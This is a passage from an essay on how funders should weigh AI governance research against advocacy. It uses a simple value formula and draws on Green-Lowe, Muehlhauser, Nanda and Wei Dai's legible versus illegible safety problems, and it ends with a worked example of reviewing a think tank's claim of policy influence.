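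Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, because research changes companies' incentives only if advocates use it, so it helps much less when there are few of them. He also lists eleven "orphaned" policies that nobody had worked out in enough detail to enact. One is a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits. Researchers proposed it in 2020, but he knew of no sample wording that a company could adopt.

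Green-Lowe describes the value of the field's work as roughly Q × P, the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. This product is never negative if the ideas have some quality, so more advocacy always helps. He expects a catastrophe under present rules, so he believes that almost any AI governance policy would be a major improvement. This means h is small in the formula above. If h is 1 instead of 12, promoting an idea is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.09.

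Much of the argument about research and advocacy depends on h. Research that raises p from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth as much as multiplying r by 2.8 if h is 12, but only as much as multiplying r by 1.2 if h is 1.

There are reasons to doubt that h is so small. One reader of the series warned that industry standards can easily create a false sense of security. The reader, who said they were giving quick opinions and were not a policy professional, considered only four of the eleven orphaned policies robustly good, and one of those not essential. They could not tell whether several others would help or harm. Suppose that four of the policies each have a 90 percent chance of being correct and the other seven each have a 40 percent chance. With h at 12, spreading advocacy evenly over all eleven produces 0.8 units of value for each unit of r, while concentrating it on the best four produces 7.8, so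 research that identifies those four is very valuable.

Green-Lowe replied that he objected to the field spending five or ten times as long proposing ideas as drafting policies, though he did not mind it having five or ten times as many ideas as drafted policies.

The count of researchers and advocates is rough. Green-Lowe classified people from job titles and online biographies and did not publish the list, though he offered to consider sharing it on request. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He had an interest in the conclusion, since the first post was partly an appeal for money and the Center later closed for lack of it. But even a ratio of 3 to 1 would support his complaint if an additional advocate would achieve more than an additional researcher would.

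Green-Lowe borrows Kingdon's idea of the policy window and thinks news coverage and strong advocates do more to get a policy passed than its exact quality does. That is a reason not to treat adoption as evidence of quality. The success metrics he suggests for advocates, such as press mentions and edits to bills, all measure r. They are sensible ways to judge a lobbyist, but a funder who used them to judge researchers would be rewarding persuasion.

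Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy recommended grants on AI governance, put identifying the right goals ahead of promoting them. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he explained that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the long-run outcome. The foundation therefore tended to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing, and advocacy only for the few it already considered worthwhile.

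Muehlhauser has since argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include government AI safety institutes, companies' safety frameworks and chip export controls. He agrees with Green-Lowe that a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to action, but he thinks there is a limit to what public argument can achieve while the evidence about the risks is unclear.

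There is good reason not to judge research by the attention it attracts, since an unknown drafter may have changed more than a famous scenario has. However, most of Muehlhauser's examples are adoptions, and calling them progress assumes that they reduce risk. Outsiders also find it hard to check claims about work behind the scenes, because the people who know what happened are mostly the grantees, their funders and officials.

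Open Philanthropy used influence as a test when it turned down Green-Lowe's group. In its letter, which he published, it praised the group's thinking on policy but judged the group's lobbying record too weak. Both sides thought influence mattered, but they disagreed about how much the group had.

### Whether good researchers are good strategists

Reputation can raise r without raising p. Nanda studies the inner workings of AI models, and after his talks people often ask him whether this research will make advanced AI safe. He thinks audiences take his answers far too seriously. He considers a good research record some, but weak, evidence of strategic judgement. A strategist needs to know things that researchers do not have to learn, such as what governments and companies will do when safety is expensive, or whether the main danger is misuse, accidents or loss of control. He adds that people's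 opinions often reflect those of whoever they talk to most.

A reader who works in AI policy suggested political influence as a better sign of strategic skill, citing people who had shaped President Biden's executive order on AI or the export controls on chips. Nanda replied that political influence seemed a very different skill. The reader then limited the claim to politicians' advisers, since politicians need many other talents to succeed. The order's compute threshold is a reason to doubt even the narrower claim, because state legislators copied it and it soon missed some of the most capable models.

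The reader also mentioned people who had spotted a major issue years before it became relevant. Nanda accepted this as evidence because it is a kind of forecasting record.

Critics of Nanda's position ask what a layperson should do instead. One argued that even other researchers probably can't tell who is a good strategist, so a researcher's authority is the best guide most people have. Nanda conceded that he had no great answer, but he looks for people who have made non-trivial predictions that came true. He also gives credit to people whose views on his own subject once seemed ridiculous to him and later turned out to be right. Because they changed his mind against his inclination, their success is more informative than that of people he had always agreed with.

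Another reader pointed out that trusting every expert less changes only how confident you are, not whom you listen to. Lower confidence can still change what you should do. Suppose an official is 70 percent confident in the register because an eminent researcher supports it, and drops to 53 percent after discounting the researcher's authority. In the formula, with b at 10 and h at 12, the value of acting falls from 3.4 to −0.3.

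Deference can do harm even when the expert is good. *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) describes Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on existential risk from advanced AI, but suggests that his followers copied his mistake of putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build such AI. The post calls this a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference". The example is hard to verify because nobody can observe how an earlier campaign would have fared, but it is plausible that people who follow the same strategist all neglect the same options.

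### Whether influence rewards work on the wrong problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, argues that influential research can do harm even if it is correct. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. The argument goes like this:

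1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
2. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so very powerful AI arrives sooner.
3. Researchers then have less time for the illegible problems, which leaders will not wait for.
4. Work on legible problems therefore has low or even negative value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

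A commonly cited legible problem is that a model might help terrorists build a biological weapon. Leaders who already worry about this will readily adopt research on it. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, asks about an illegible problem, whether people must understand how to do philosophy well before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. If Dai is right, a funder who rewards adoption will draw researchers towards the problems that need the least help.

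Dai objects to choosing problems by how easily leaders accept the answers, but not to influence itself, because making a problem legible means persuading people that it exists.

Several readers doubted step 1, which one called the "halt assumption". That reader noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety failures. A commenter on Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, argued that a leader who slowed down would face pressure from investors, lose their job or fall behind rivals, so stopping a release would take more than one worried leader.

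How much this matters depends on how likely leaders are to wait. Suppose a team can spend a year on a legible problem. If leaders will wait for a solution, the work brings the release forward, and the lost time cuts the chance of solving an illegible problem by 10 percentage points. If leaders will not wait, the work does not change the release date and raises the chance of solving the legible problem in time by 5 points. If the two problems are equally dangerous, the work does more good than harm when the chance that leaders will wait is below one in three.

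Dai replied to this objection by limiting the argument to problems likely to delay a release. This version avoids the halt assumption, but it may apply to only a few problems. One critic noted that many legible problems do not delay releases. For example, a company would not postpone a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was mediocre, even though a better document could make the model safer. The critic also thought that researchers can do their most useful work once a problem is legible, because they can then test solutions by experiment. Dai had anticipated a related reply from the researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem can teach skills needed for a less legible one.

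Dai's argument also makes it hard for reviewers to judge ignored research. Officials may ignore a paper because its problem is real but hard to see, or because there is no problem, and the lack of influence looks the same in both cases. Any author of ignored research could claim to be working on an illegible problem. Reviewers could check whether people outside the author's circle accept that the problem is real after studying the argument. They could also check the author's record. Dai has listed the problems he tried to make legible over the years and says some have become more so. A reviewer could compare the dates of his warnings with the dates when others took up the same problems.

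### What a reviewer can ask

*What's wrong with grantmaking* describes grantmakers as judging proposals on the project's value and the applicant's fit, which includes how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Green-Lowe wants AI safety funders to use written scores instead of general impressions. In the grant rounds he used to run for homelessness services, a programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised.

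Unlike a flat, which is the result a housing funder wants, a law on AI is only a step towards the result a funder of strategy research wants. Strategy research therefore needs separate marks for influence and soundness. Ideally, someone who doesn't know whether the work was adopted should mark its soundness, because people tend to think better of reasoning that has succeeded.

Suppose a foundation gave a think tank $400,000 and has now received the final report. The think tank says that its paper on registering training runs "led to" a national law, that two other countries followed, and that a large AI company endorsed the idea. A reviewer could ask five questions about the report.

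1. *Which claim did the institution adopt?* The law requires registration and uses the paper's threshold. It leaves out the trained office to follow up entries and the yearly review. The government's published reasons mention the number of companies and the demand for electricity, but not cyberattacks. The ministry has therefore endorsed the count and the legal definition, but not the forecast.
2. *Who checked it?* The ministry asked for chip purchase records and found ten companies instead of nine, so the count was nearly right. Nobody tested the forecast. The company that endorsed the register had its lawyers review the cost of complying, which is no evidence about whether registration prevents accidents.
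3. *What would the adopter have done without it?* An official shows the reviewer a draft from four months before the paper appeared. It already contained a register, with a higher threshold. The reviewer concludes that the ministry had a 70 percent chance of passing a similar law anyway, so r is about 0.3.
4. *Who else adopted it independently?* One of the two other countries hired the same adviser and copied the text. The other surveyed its own companies and chose a different threshold. Only the second adds much evidence, and only about the count and the threshold.
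5. *What would show it to be wrong?* The think tank's report does not say. The reviewer proposes two tests for the next 18 months. The threshold fails if more than a quarter of the models that pass a fixed test of hacking ability were trained below it. The claim that registration leads to earlier testing fails if officials hear about new runs but test none of the models before release. If the ministry never hires anyone to do the tests, nobody will have tried the idea as the paper described it.

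The think tank implies that the law would not exist without the paper (r = 1) and that it will almost certainly work (p = 0.9), for which the formula gives a value of 7.8. The reviewer puts r at 0.3 and p at 0.45 for a register without a trained office, which gives −0.6. Adding the office might raise p to 0.65 and the value to about 0.7.

The reviewer gives the paper a moderate mark for influence and a good one for the soundness of its count, and leaves the forecast unmarked until someone has examined it. The paper recommended the office, so the law's omission of that office should not lower the mark for soundness. The think tank has asked for a second grant to promote the register in five more countries. The reviewer advises the foundation to fund a plan for the missing office and an outside check of the forecast before funding any promotion.
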